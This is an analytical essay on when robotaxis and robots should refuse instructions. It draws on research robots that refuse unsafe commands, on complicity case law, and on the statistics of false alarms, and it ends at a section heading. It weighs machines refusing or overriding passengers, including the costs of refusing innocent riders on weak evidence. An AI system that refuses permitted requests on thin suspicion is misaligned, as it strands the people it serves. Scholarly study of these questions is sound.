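Companies that serve the public commonly forbid customers to use their services for anything unlawful. In a robotaxi's terms of service, such a clause would be a purpose-based rule, since whether a trip to a bank is lawful depends on what the passenger does there. But the clause provides no way to detect a breach. In the getaway case, a rider carrying stolen shorts breaks it, and the car still takes him home. The clause mainly gives the company grounds to close an account afterwards.

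Anyone who wants a car to act on a passenger's purpose will be tempted to use a condition that stands in for it. A ban on weapons is partly such a condition. Most people with a gun in a taxi aren't about to shoot anybody, but a gun is much easier to see than an intention. A list of addresses from a court order is a more precise substitute. A man barred from a house might be going there to return a set of keys, but the car should still refuse to take him, because the order applies whatever his reason.

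Condition-based refusal is often the safe option, because a rider can see the rule, check whether the fact is right and complain if it isn't. But a rule that is easy to check can still be a bad one, since its condition can stand in for a purpose that should be private. In the clinic case, the clinic's address is as easy to put on a list as a former wife's. A state that penalises the treatment could try to make operators block every clinic across the border, and the software could do this without inferring why anyone was going. It would also turn away the clinic's receptionist on her way to work.

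### Five tests for an instruction

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out to build a robot that could reject an instruction and explain why. They thought that robots would increasingly be able to do things that they should not do in a particular situation, so that inability could not remain the only excuse. Before a robot accepts an instruction to do X, it should pass five tests:

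1. *Knowledge.* Does the robot know how to do X?
2. *Capacity.* Is it physically able to do X, both normally and now?
3. *Goal priority and timing.* Can it do X right now, given what else it has to do?
4. *Social role and obligation.* Does its role oblige it to do X for this person?
5. *Normative permissibility.* Would doing X violate a principle?

They programmed part of this into the control software of a small humanoid robot called Nao. The central rule is:

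obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a result that somebody wants as a goal if it is obligated to bring the result about and has no permission to leave it undone. Obligations come from roles. If a supervisor wants a result, the robot is obligated to bring it about, unless the result belongs to a set of goals reserved for an administrator. In this program, the robot has permission to leave a result undone only if the result is unsafe, which means that it could harm an agent, including the robot itself.

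In the demonstration, a man tells the robot to sit down and stand up, and it does both. It is standing at the edge of a surface when he tells it to walk forward. The robot accepts the goal and starts its walking routine, which checks the sonar and fails. The robot says that it can't walk forward because there is no support ahead. When he repeats the command, the robot doesn't start the routine. The missing support is now among its stored beliefs, so the safety principle applies, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The man says, "I will catch you." The robot says okay, and it walks the next time he gives the command.

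The robot gives in because its programmers allowed for exceptions. Under their rule, walking off an edge could harm the robot unless an exception applies, and the man's promise counts as one. This is sensible for a robot on a table with its operator in front of it. If it could never accept reassurance, it would be stuck there until somebody rewrote its rules.

*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, a later paper by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, gives reasons for the tests of role and permissibility. A robot without a sense of roles might follow any stranger's orders. A robot that didn't understand property might respond to a builder's request for another plank by tearing one off the neighbour's fence. The paper argues that if someone orders a robot off a cliff, an objection is useful whether he has made a mistake or means harm. It alerts him to a mistake, and it may protect the robot's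 owner from malice. The same could be true of a car. An objection would help a passenger who has picked the wrong address from his saved places, and it might protect someone at the destination whom a passenger means to harm.

The table applies the five tests to two of the cases.

| Test | Restraining order | Spoken threat |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Passes: the car can find the address | Passes |
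| Capacity | Passes: the car has enough charge and the address is in the service area | Passes: the car is already on its way |
| Priority and timing | Passes: no other task comes first | Passes |
| Social role | Passes, because he is a customer, unless the operator keeps such addresses out of customers' hands | Passes, unless a threat ends the operator's obligation to him |
| Permissibility | Fails only if the operator has the court order on file | Fails only if the software treats his words as evidence of possible harm |

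If the order is on file, the operator could use either of the last two tests to have the car refuse. It could write a principle that forbids taking this man to this house. Or it could borrow the distinction between supervisors and administrators and let only its own staff approve the address, in which case his request creates no obligation and the car needs no moral principle to refuse it. If the order is not on file, nothing he has said or done is unusual, so he passes all five tests and the car takes him to her door.

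A refusal can also reveal information. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, want robots to give the true reason for a refusal, but they warn that openness with the wrong person can backfire. Suppose the woman has moved and the man has three possible addresses for her. If he asks for a car to each in turn and the app declines one because of a court order, he knows where she lives. An operator could reduce the risk by giving a vaguer reason, or by letting him book and having an employee deal with it. But then a rider whom the software has confused with somebody else would also get the vague reason, and would find it harder to correct the mistake.

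The spoken threat fails the permissibility test, but so would any car journey, because the principle as written lets the robot refuse anything that could possibly harm someone. This didn't matter for the robot on the table, because its programmers had supplied a specific rule about edges. For a car, they would need a rule about threats, probably one that accounts for how likely and how severe the harm would be, which the program's true-or-false statements cannot express. Logic alone also cannot determine how likely a flagged trip is to be harmful, so that has to be estimated from evidence.

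The timing is also a problem, because the tests begin when somebody gives an instruction, and this passenger gave his before he made the threat. Scheutz and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may discover a violation while carrying out a task and be unable to finish. For a car, that means deciding where to stop and how to deal with an angry passenger.

### Why a passenger's reassurance is weaker than a promise to catch

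A passenger whose car objects to his destination will probably try to reassure it, perhaps by saying that he was joking or that he only wants to talk to the woman he is going to see. If the car's software accepted this the way the Nao robot accepted "I will catch you", it would agree and keep driving.

By 2022, Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University had a robot that was harder to persuade. It first checks whether the speaker has the authority to give the instruction, then whether it can carry the instruction out, whether it is permitted or obliged to, and whether doing so would break a norm. In one demonstration, a person tells the robot to walk backward, and it declines because it has no rear sensors. When the person says the area behind it is safe, the robot replies that it cannot know this because it does not trust him. Its rule is to believe what it cannot check only if it trusts the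 source. Scheutz and colleagues admit that this reply is "painfully transparent" and might offend people.

A car would need at least that much caution, because a passenger's reassurance is worse evidence than the promise to catch the robot. The man who made that promise was about to act in front of the robot, and a better robot could have checked whether his hands were out. If he had let it fall, everyone would have known within a second, and the damage would have been to a machine that his own laboratory presumably wanted to keep. A passenger who says he only wants to talk is describing what he will do behind a closed door, where the car can't check, and if he is lying, someone else could get hurt.

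The man would also say he meant no harm whether or not it was true. A statement is evidence only to the extent that people are more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 out of 100 harmless passengers would say they meant no harm if a car asked, and that 90 out of 100 dangerous ones would say the same. That answer would multiply the odds of danger by 90/95, or about 0.95, so odds of one to four would become about one to 4.2. The answer is therefore almost no evidence that he is harmless, and a rule that let it cancel the car's objection would let through any dangerous passenger willing to lie.

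Some reassurances are better than that because they can be checked. If a man says the court lifted the order last week, the court's records will show whether it did. The 2022 robot uses this approach, either checking for itself or asking a source it trusts. This works for orders, appointments and anything else that leaves a record, but not for a claim about intentions such as "I only want to talk".

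The demonstrations in this line of research also avoid the problem of purpose by design. Scheutz and colleagues say that they will not discuss cases where the robot misreads the speaker's intention, by which they mean what the speaker is asking for, such as whether "can you do a squat?" is a question or a request. In a taxi, that part is easy, because an address is hard to misunderstand. But their robots never have to work out a further purpose, such as what a passenger wants to do at the address. One refuses to hand over a mug because it belongs to somebody called Ravenna, who has not given permission. Another refuses to let go of a knife because its arms are raised and a person is standing in front of it. These refusals are condition-based, in the terms used here, because they rest on facts about the mug, the knife and the people nearby. The robots would have refused a friend as well as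 a thief. The researchers call the general problem "AI-hard", partly because a robot would have to work out an action's long-term effects and the risks to people who aren't directly involved, who in a taxi's case include the person at the destination.

### The guide dog's five steps

A guide dog is trained to disobey its blind handler's command to go forward if a car is coming. Computer scientists Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone used this behavior as the model for a robot guide, and Mirsky restates their procedure in five steps.

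The machine starts with *global objectives*, which are standing goals such as keeping the handler safe. It then works out the *local objectives*, or what the handler wants at the moment, such as reaching a shop across the road. Through *plan recognition*, it infers how the handler means to get there, for example by crossing here and now. In the *consistency check*, it compares that plan with both sets of objectives and finds that crossing now conflicts with keeping the handler safe. The last step is *mediation*, in which the machine can propose another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

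A robot using this procedure looks further ahead than one using the five tests. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot's handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing he can't manage. A robot that tested only the instruction would take the turn, but one that recognises his plan can immediately suggest another route to his destination. Mediation also lets a robot ask before refusing, whereas the robot on the table could only accept or reject an instruction.

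In the restraining order case, the car would have to look ahead, because the drive is harmless and the trouble starts afterwards. A guide robot's standing goal is to protect the person giving the instructions, but this rider isn't the one in danger, so the car would need a wider goal that covered other people. The local objective, to get to the house, is plain. Plan recognition is harder, because the car has only an address and a man sitting quietly. Mirsky says that this step takes a theory of mind, an ability to work out what another person thinks and intends. The guide robot gets a good deal of help with it, because the street is in view and the handler wants to be understood, but the car gets no such help. If the car wrongly infers that the man is collecting his daughter, the consistency check will find nothing wrong, even if it works perfectly.

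Mediation can work at the crossing because the handler wants to arrive alive and would accept a better route. It can't work for a man who means to attack someone at a house, because changing the route there wouldn't solve the problem. Mediation does suit a car very well in the hospital emergency. The car could offer a nearer hospital or call an ambulance to meet it on the way, and the passenger would welcome either.

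Mirsky acknowledges this limit. She recommends that researchers begin by assuming "full alignment" between the machine's objectives and those of its human teammates, and that they study fully cooperative settings such as guide robots before harder ones like law enforcement. Two years earlier, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) had proposed using the procedure for a service robot in an elderly care home, where the robot and the residents mostly want the same things (*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*). A car that tries to stop its passenger from committing a crime is much closer to law enforcement than to these cooperative settings.

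She also explains why machines that overrule people have so far appeared mainly in navigation, in vehicles on land, under water and in the air. Navigation has a clear goal, well-defined rules such as traffic laws, and reliable, real-time sensor data. Surgery, education and mental health lack these, and a machine working in them would have to model what people intend, often with little or delayed feedback. Judging why a man wants to go to an address is more like mental health work than navigation, so a car that is excellent at driving him there may still be very bad at judging his reasons.

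### Lists, thresholds and learnt refusals

Slavkovik and colleagues focus more on how a refusal fits into the whole exchange between a person and a machine. In the life-cycle they describe, the machine first checks whether a request is feasible. It then checks whether carrying out the request would be safe for the user, the surroundings and the machine itself, whether it would break a legal, ethical or social norm, and whether it would be efficient, given the machine's other responsibilities. If the machine refuses, it has to give its reasons. The person may then contest the refusal, which makes the machine reconsider the request, and may overrule some kinds of refusal but not others.

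This adds a stage after the machine has said no, which the five tests lacked, but it doesn't add a way to discover a purpose. In the example of conscientious objection, somebody asks an assistant robot to write phishing emails and send them to a list of people. The robot can tell that this is wrong because the request describes the fraud. A robotaxi passenger who plans an assault asks only to go to 14 Elm Street, and a check for broken norms finds nothing wrong with that request. The spoken threat is an exception because the passenger reveals his purpose himself.

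Checking every request in full would be slow, so the paper sketches three ways to decide when a machine should consider refusing. The simplest is a fixed set of tasks, contexts or users that the machine always refuses, and the authors' examples include every request from a person named Michael. Service areas and lists of addresses from court orders work this way. The authors like that reasons and overrides are simple with this design, but they think it is not very robust. The man in the restraining order case can still ask for the house next door, and a longer list that covered the whole street would also stop him from visiting a dentist there.

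The second design runs the checks only when a request crosses some threshold, for example because it interrupts another task or raises a concern about a norm. The threshold can change with experience. If a car has had too many accidents at night with a human at the wheel, it might stop letting people take over at night. An operator could similarly score each trip's destination for risk and have staff review trips above a certain score. This would allow for degrees of suspicion, which the five tests do not. But while the company can count accidents, it would have to infer a passenger's purpose from the hour, the address and the ride history, and someone would have to show that these are good evidence of what passengers intend.

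In the learnt design, the machine picks some requests at random, puts them through all the checks, and builds its own list from patterns in the contexts, tasks and users that give it reason to refuse. This could work well for conditions. A car might learn that trips to a certain street often fail on market days because stalls block the road, and start checking before it accepts one. It gets corrected because it reaches the street and finds the stalls. The car gets no such correction about passengers' purposes, so those patterns can be no better than the checks that produced them. If the checks wrongly flag men who visit the same house late on Fridays, the system will learn to check such men more closely.

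## The argument that a car should not help with a planned crime

If a passenger told a taxi driver that he was on his way to beat up his former wife, most people would think badly of the driver for taking him there, even though the driver never laid a hand on her. The driver would be complicit, meaning responsible for another person's wrong through knowingly helping with it. Applied to a robotaxi, the argument runs as follows:

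1. Knowingly helping with a serious wrong is itself wrong.
2. Carrying a person to the place where he will commit the wrong is help.
3. The operator, through the car, can know what he means to do there.
4. Refusing the trip costs less than the harm.
5. So the car should refuse.

This argument has a gap. It relies on the principle that knowingly helping with a crime is wrong, but its premise is only that the operator *can* know about the crime. An operator that could have found out about a planned attack, but didn't, has not knowingly helped anyone. The conclusion therefore covers only trips whose purpose the operator already knows, unless operators have a duty to find out, which needs a separate argument.

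The argument also combines the idea that people should not take part in a wrong with the idea that they should prevent harm when they can. A driver who orders the man out of the taxi and does nothing else has stopped taking part, but he may not have prevented any harm. Avoiding complicity is therefore a reason to refuse the ride but not to call the police. A duty to prevent harm could be a reason to do both, and it might sometimes favour calling the police over refusing.

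### Lin's restraining order

The restraining order case comes from Patrick Lin's *What If Your Autonomous Car Keeps Routing You Past Krispy Kreme?* (2014), an essay mostly about advertising. Lin imagines a car that takes a new route past a doughnut shop because its data show that the owner can't resist doughnuts. He then asks what else a car might do with such data.

Lin starts with a man in Massachusetts whom police had arrested a couple of weeks earlier. The man's Google+ account had allegedly emailed an invitation to everyone in his address book without his knowledge, including a former girlfriend with a restraining order against him. Lin thinks a car could make a similar mistake by driving a registered sex offender past a school that he has to stay 2,000 feet away from. In both examples the machine causes the breach, and a car programmed with the rule would help its passenger by taking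 another street.

Lin argues that car manufacturers might have a duty to work out where a driver should not go. A car company's vice-president had boasted at a trade show that his company knew everyone who broke the law, because it had GPS in their cars, and said that it gave the data to nobody. Lin asks whether "capability implies responsibility", meaning whether someone with information that could prevent serious harm has to act on it. He compares the company to an intelligence agency whose data strongly suggest a coming terrorist attack. It would seem wrong for the agency not to warn the public or try to stop the attack. If car companies can draw such conclusions from their data, Lin writes, "they probably should do it when it matters". In "some distant future", when GPS and other methods can locate most people, a car could tell that its driver was about to violate a restraining order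 and refuse to take him.

He also answers the complaint that a machine ought to do as it is told. Engineers design automated cars to disregard orders that are imminently risky, so refusing human orders is "sometimes a feature, not a bug". He is right that disobedience is not a fault in itself. But a car that refuses to drive to a house can't rely on a measured distance, as it can when it refuses to drive into a wall, and its passenger usually won't be grateful.

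The essay's main worry counts somewhat against its most famous example. Lin concludes that the real problem with advertising in cars is that it lets third parties control the car for their own interests instead of the owner's. But a car that refuses a trip to protect the woman at the address also puts a third party first. Lin could reply that she has a court order and may be in danger, whereas the doughnut shop is only trying to sell doughnuts. That seems a good reply, but it means that a car may sometimes work against its owner, and that somebody has to decide whose claims are strong enough to justify that.

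### Whether being able to know creates a duty to know

In Lin's example, an intelligence agency, which exists to look for attacks, already has strong evidence of one. The example supports acting on such evidence but not collecting more, and little follows from it about companies whose business is driving people to work. The example also supports warning and intervening, which go further than declining to help.

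The car Lin describes would need data on the court order, who was in the car and, since he mentions pinpointing most people's locations, the protected person's current location. A woman who wanted this protection would have to let car companies track her. Using a list of addresses instead would require much less data, but it wouldn't stop the man from going to the supermarket where she is shopping.

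Being able to collect information can't be enough to create a duty to collect it, because that duty would have no obvious limit. Waymo, for example, could change its policy on cabin microphones and hear every threat a passenger makes, but it would also hear everything else passengers say. That would be a large loss of privacy for the sake of very few trips.

A duty that covered only information the company already had would be too narrow, because a company could avoid it by making sure it had less information. Suppose an operator refused to accept copies of court orders so that it could always say it hadn't known about them. It would seem about as much to blame as an operator that accepted the orders and ignored them.

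A more modest duty avoids both problems. An operator should act on serious and specific information that it already has or that someone with good reason gives it, and it should provide a way to submit such information, but it need not search for it. Under this rule, a woman could send the company her court order and expect it to block her address. The company would not have to eavesdrop on its customers in case one of them mentioned her.

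This is close to what people expect of a taxi driver. He should not ignore a threat he has heard, but nobody expects him to search court records before he drives off. An operator's software could search them in a fraction of a second, so the operator has a weaker claim that checking is too much trouble. The taxi driver, though, has the advantage of being in the car, where he can see the passenger's face.

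A human driver can also get hurt. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, considered the case of a driver whose car had carried murderers. LCCSA's *Lynch v Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland* (1975), a one-line record kept by a London solicitors' association, notes that prosecutors charged him with aiding and abetting and that his defence was duress, a claim that he had acted under threat. A robotaxi can't be frightened, and its remote staff are out of the passenger's reach. Its operator therefore has less excuse than a human driver for going along with a violent passenger, unless the passenger is threatening someone else in the car.

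### How much an accomplice has to know

On the evening of 3 January 1976, a man came to James Maxwell's house in County Antrim, Northern Ireland, and told him to follow in his own car. Maxwell belonged to the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF), a banned paramilitary organisation that had bombed pubs owned by Roman Catholics. His job was to guide another car to the Crosskeys Inn, which had a Catholic owner, and then go home. He drove past the inn without stopping. A man from the other car ran in and left a pipe bomb in the hall while 30 to 40 people were in the bar. The owner's son pulled the burning fuse and detonator from the pipe and threw them into the road, where the detonator exploded.

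According to the House of Lords' *R v Maxwell (Note)* (1978), when police asked Maxwell whether he had known what was going to happen, he answered, "I knew something was on but nobody told me what it was." His lawyer argued that a man can't aid a crime he doesn't know about, but the trial court in Belfast convicted him and the House of Lords dismissed his appeal. According to a summary of the case, *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Maxwell*, he knew that the men in the Cortina intended a violent attack on the inn, whether by shooting, bombing or fire. He did not need to know which, as long as the crime they committed was one of several they were likely to commit.

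Maxwell's role was close to a robotaxi's, since he only showed a car the way to an address. But he knew far more than a robotaxi operator normally would. He knew who had sent him and what that organisation did to Catholic pubs, which left only a few possible purposes for the trip, all of them violent. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases* describes a Court of Appeal decision that set a similar limit. An accessory must know what type of crime the other person intends, and knowing that they plan "some illegal venture" is not enough. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court cites Maxwell's case among others for the rule that an accessory must intend to assist the crime and must know any existing facts that make it criminal.

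Maxwell's case applies directly to the spoken threat. If a passenger says he is going to hurt the person at the address, a driver who believes him knows the type of crime, and could not excuse himself by saying he didn't know whether the passenger would use his fists or a knife. The case doesn't help in deciding whether to believe the passenger.

In the restraining order case, the operator may not need to know why the man wants to go to the house. Going there is itself an offence, so an operator with the order on file knows the type of crime. If it doesn't have the order, it knows only that a customer wants to go to a house, so it could not be complicit.

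### Knowing about a crime and intending to further it

American courts distinguish between knowing that one is helping a criminal and intending to help him. Under the federal rule, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a person aids and abets a crime only if he does something to further it and intends to make it easier to commit.

Justus Rosemond went with two others to sell a pound of marijuana in a park. The buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers, possibly Rosemond, fired at him. Prosecutors charged Rosemond with using a gun in a drug deal or helping someone else use one. The Court decided that a person who takes an active part in a drug deal, knowing beforehand that a companion will be armed, intends an armed drug deal. He can't defend himself by saying he disliked the gun. But this applies only if he knew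 about the gun early enough to do something about it, above all to walk away. If he first learns of the gun when somebody fires it, he may have no realistic chance to quit.

Under this rule, a getaway driver who knows that his friends will rob a bank at gunpoint counts as intending the armed robbery, because he has joined it. A robotaxi company that sells the same service to everyone has not joined a passenger's crime, and courts have been slower to treat such a seller's knowledge as intent.

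The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lauria* (1967) is the most useful case on sellers. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service. He told police that nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes, that he kept separate records for them, and that "as long as they pay their bills we tolerate them". He had also been a client of one of them. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution. The court found that he knew about the crimes but that the evidence did not show he intended to further them.

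The court listed circumstances in which a supplier's knowledge can show intent. The supplier may have a stake in the crime, for instance by charging criminals inflated prices. His product may have no lawful use, or he may sell far more of it than lawful customers would want. None of these applied to Lauria, and none would normally apply to a robotaxi operator, which charges criminals the same fares as other passengers.

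The court also considered the seriousness of the crime. A seller of petrol who knows his customer will use it for Molotov cocktails can be liable on that knowledge alone. Knowledge is not enough for misdemeanours, the less serious class of crimes. The court thought the benefits of suppressing petty crime might not be worth the disruption to everyday life from "amateur law enforcement and private officiousness". It left open whether knowledge would be enough for every felony.

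This reasoning distinguishes between the test cases. A passenger who credibly says that he is going to kill someone is like the man buying petrol for Molotov cocktails. In the getaway case, the theft is over, so the ride can only help the thief escape. The California Court of Appeal notes that a person who helps an offender escape is liable as an accessory only if the offence was a felony, which stealing a few pairs of shorts usually isn't. The restraining order case is harder, because breaching an order is also usually a misdemeanour in California. By the logic of *Lauria*, an operator that knew the man was barred from the house, but had no reason to expect violence, might take him there without becoming a party to his offence, though the woman who lives there would probably still feel unsafe.

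Her reaction shows how much legal and moral complicity can differ. The judges in *Lauria* were deciding whom the state may punish, and had good reason to be cautious. A company that has received a court order can hold itself to a higher standard, especially when complying costs it only one fare.

More recent decisions protect companies that know only generally that some customers are criminals. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that seven American gunmakers had aided illegal sales to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. According to the decision's syllabus, an official summary written by court staff, an ordinary merchant is not liable merely for knowing that some fraction of her customers will misuse her goods. Failing to act also rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless there is a separate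 duty to act.

The syllabus contrasts two earlier cases. A mail-order pharmacy had sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when a typical physician bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. It had also offered him discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and ignored warnings from law enforcement. The Court held that the pharmacy could be convicted. Twitter and other social media companies had allegedly "stood back and watched" while knowing that supporters of the terrorist group ISIS used their platforms. That was not enough to make the companies liable for an ISIS attack.

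In March 2026 the Court ruled similarly in a case about internet access. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports that the Court refused to hold the internet provider Cox liable merely for failing to cut off customers who pirated music. According to Justia's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a provider is liable only if it induced the piracy or tailored its service to piracy. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but complained that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability". This copyright ruling does not govern taxis, though an operator that left a shoplifter's account open would be in a position rather like Cox's.

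These rulings are somewhat reassuring for robotaxi operators. Waymo does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some of its passengers are planning crimes. The cases do not settle whether that changes once an employee learns what a particular passenger is planning. Twitter left its service running for everyone, whereas a robotaxi takes a particular passenger to a particular address. If an employee hears the passenger threaten the person who lives there, continuing the ride looks more like an act than a failure to act.

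### Whose complicity it is when nobody drives

A car can't be an accomplice in the ordinary sense, because it has no intention to further a crime. "The car should refuse" must therefore mean that somebody should make it refuse, and who that is depends on what each person knew about the plan.

The clearest case is a passenger who calls Rider Support and says he is going to kill his brother. The employee who takes the call is in nearly the same position as a taxi driver, because she knows about the threat and may be able to end the ride before he arrives. If she does nothing, she may share responsibility for what follows. If company rules forbid her to interfere with a destination, much of that responsibility moves to the managers who wrote them.

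Now suppose that software picks out the same words from a recording and stores them on a server, where an engineer finds them a week later. It would be hard to say that anyone knowingly helped. In *Rosemond*, the U.S. Supreme Court required knowledge that comes early enough to act on, and here no person knew until the ride was over. The company may still deserve blame for building a system that detects threats without alerting anyone, but that would be carelessness rather than complicity. It calls for a different remedy, which is to send the alert to someone who can act on it.

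Information can also be split within a company. A lawyer in its head office may have the restraining order while the dispatch software has the destination, and neither is enough alone. The law on individual accomplices was not made for this situation, and it seems fairer to ask whether the company took reasonable care to connect the two once it had accepted the order.

The argument is harder to apply to private cars. The owner is often the passenger, and he can't be his own accomplice. The manufacturer may have sold him the car years earlier, and is more like the gunmakers Mexico sued than like a taxi driver. It might learn about a particular trip if it still supervises the car remotely, but otherwise it has no part in the trip. The argument from complicity is therefore mainly about robotaxis and the people who run them.

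### Dubljević on malicious intent

Veljko Dubljević (2020), in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, approaches the question through the ethics of crashes. He complains that writers on driverless cars mostly ask whether the car should protect its occupants or minimise the number of people hurt. Neither rule takes account of people who use the car to do something bad.

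His alternative is the agent-deed-consequence (ADC) model, which he offers both as a description of how people make moral judgements and as a guide to making them. It divides a judgement into ratings of the agent's intention, the deed and the outcome, each of which is good or bad. These ratings combine into an overall judgement of whether the conduct is acceptable, so a good intention and a good outcome can make up for a deed that would otherwise be wrong. For example, running a red light is normally bad, but less so when the driver is getting out of the way of an ambulance.

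*What Ethical Models for Autonomous Vehicles Don’t Address*, North Carolina State University's press release about the paper, gives the example about malice. An empty driverless car is about to hit a car with five people in it, and can avoid them only by swerving off the road and hitting a pedestrian. A rule that minimises casualties would have it hit the pedestrian. But suppose the five are terrorists who want the pedestrian dead and have arranged the situation because they know how the software will respond. Dubljević suggests that one might then want the car to hit the terrorists instead.

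His general point also applies to destinations. Two passengers can order the same ride to the same house, and their intentions can make it right to carry one and wrong to carry the other. The warning about people who exploit a known rule applies too. If cars stopped for any threat, an abusive husband could keep his wife from leaving by shouting a threat through the window of her taxi.

Much of the rest does not apply to destinations. The example stipulates that the five people are terrorists, but in practice the main difficulty is finding that out. In a crash, the car can also rate the deed and the outcome, since swerving into a pedestrian is plainly bad on both counts. When a passenger chooses a destination, the deed is an ordinary drive and the outcome is still in the future, so the judgment depends almost entirely on the passenger's intention, which the car is least able to rate. The model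 works better in the hospital emergency, where the passenger announces his intention, the deed is running a red light, and the car can estimate the chance of hitting somebody.

The model also rates the conduct of one agent at a time. It can rate the passenger's plan as wrong, but it needs a further principle, complicity, to explain why his bad intention makes it wrong for someone else to drive him.

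Dubljević does not claim that the model is ready for use. In his experiments, people judged written descriptions, and he wants further studies in virtual reality and driving simulators before any supposedly ethical vehicle regularly shares the road with people.

### Cars as weapons and cars as transport

Dubljević also mentions terrorists who drive vehicles into crowds, and others have worried that driverless cars would make this easier. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Black (2018) repeats a claim by the Finnish security firm F-Secure that it had "concrete evidence" that ISIS was considering self-driving cars for ramming attacks or in place of suicide bombers. He also reports the FBI's concern that a passenger fleeing in a driverless car would have his hands free to shoot.

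A self-driving car should refuse to hit people, whoever gives the order, and it can do this without information about the passenger's purpose. The systems that brake for pedestrians will stop a passenger from using the car to ram people unless someone has tampered with them. Refusing a manoeuvre in this way is a matter for engineers and computer security staff. A car with a bomb in the boot is a harder case because every manoeuvre on the way may be lawful. The useful check in that case is on the cargo, since sensors or staff could in principle detect the bomb.

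The argument from complicity is needed when the car only provides transport. The attacker rides quietly to the address and gets out, and the car does only what it does for every other customer. A passenger who shoots from the window is a case in between, because his crime happens during the ride, when a camera can see the gun.

### If the passenger takes another car

One objection to refusing is that the passenger will get there anyway, by walking, taking a bus, driving himself or ordering a car from a competitor. Refusals would then protect nobody, and they would inconvenience some innocent passengers whom the car wrongly suspected.

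Defenders of the complicity argument can reply that whether help is wrong does not depend on whether it was necessary. A shopkeeper who sells petrol to an arsonist is not excused because the arsonist could have bought it across the road. The law on accomplices is much the same. In *Rosemond*, the U.S. Supreme Court quotes a nineteenth-century treatise in which the quantity of assistance is "immaterial" as long as the accomplice did something to aid the crime. Maxwell's help was presumably unnecessary too, since the attackers he guided could have found the Crosskeys Inn with a map.

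This reply is sound as far as taking part is concerned, but it gives up on the claim that refusing prevents harm. To defend that claim one has to show that refusal sometimes stops an attack. Let *p* be the probability that a passenger means to attack someone, *d* the probability that refusing him would prevent the attack, *H* the harm of the attack, and *C* the harm of stranding an innocent passenger. Refusing prevents more harm than it causes when

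*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongly refused ride and that one flagged passenger in 100 is dangerous. If refusal prevents one attack in ten, the left side is 10*C* and the right side is 0.99*C*, so refusing is clearly worthwhile. If refusal prevents only one attack in 200, the left side falls to 0.5*C* and refusing does more harm than good. The result depends just as heavily on *p*, which is how often the operator's suspicions are right.

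The strongest reason to think that *d* is above zero is that a refusal delays the passenger. A man who has to find another way across town may calm down or sober up, and the woman he is looking for may leave for work. A refusal would delay him longer at three in the morning in a suburb without buses than outside a railway station with a queue of taxis. It would also delay him longer if most taxis were robotaxis and their operators shared their refusals, but a mistaken refusal would then be far worse for an innocent passenger, who could be barred from every robotaxi in the city.

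Delay does little good, however, unless someone uses the time to warn the woman or send the police. Otherwise, an angry man may simply arrive twenty minutes later and angrier. He may also come in his own car, and the operator would then lose the ability to track his location and predict to the minute when he will reach her door. A robotaxi may also be easier for the police to stop. In Los Angeles, a Waymo carrying a fleeing robber pulled over for them, which most getaway drivers would not do.

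Keeping out of the crime and protecting its victim can therefore require different actions. An operator concerned only with its own part would end the ride as soon as it heard a credible threat. One concerned with the woman might keep the car moving on a longer route while an employee spoke to the police. It would not be trying to further the attack, so it would lack the intent that American law requires of an accomplice. In *Rosemond*, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly observed that a man who notices a gun during a drug deal may reduce the danger by finishing the sale instead of running away. But the company would also be driving its passenger around under false pretences, and if he was only joking, he would have a serious complaint.

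## Judging intent, and the cost of false alarms

How often an operator's suspicions are right depends on both the quality of the evidence and how rare dangerous passengers are. If they are rare enough, nearly everyone the software flags will be innocent, even if it flags only one in every thousand innocent trips.

### What an address, an object or a remark reveals

Statisticians measure how well a piece of evidence separates harmful trips from innocent ones with the *likelihood ratio*. This is the share of harmful trips where the evidence appears divided by the share of innocent trips where it appears. A ratio of one leaves the odds that a trip is harmful unchanged, while a ratio of 100 multiplies them by 100.

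For most addresses the ratio is close to one, because attackers and other riders alike go to houses and flats. The car can infer more from an address that people visit for only one purpose, such as the clinic, but those riders have the best reason to keep their purpose private.

Ride history adds little evidence of intent, and it can mislead. A commuter who makes an unusual trip to a new street at three in the morning may be visiting a new boyfriend or working a night shift. In the restraining order case, the history may even make the ride look safer. If the man used to live at the house, he has probably ridden there hundreds of times.

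Visible objects are better evidence, since few innocent riders carry a rifle in plain view. But a camera can mistake a toy for a gun, as in San Mateo, or attribute a gun left on the seat to the next passenger. It will also miss a knife in a pocket.

A passenger's words can be the best evidence of what he intends, because he is the one who knows. But dangerous passengers usually keep quiet, and many harmless people say they are going to kill someone when they are only annoyed. Waymo also wouldn't record what passengers say on an ordinary ride.

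A court record is reliable evidence that a judge barred a man from a house, but it can be out of date.

An operator could combine several weak signs. If they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so a late hour with a ratio of two and a first visit with a ratio of three would together raise the odds sixfold (both ratios are invented). But these two signs are probably not independent, since people going to a party often arrive late at an address they haven't visited before. Multiplying the ratios would then count much the same fact twice.

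### How well software detects violence and intent

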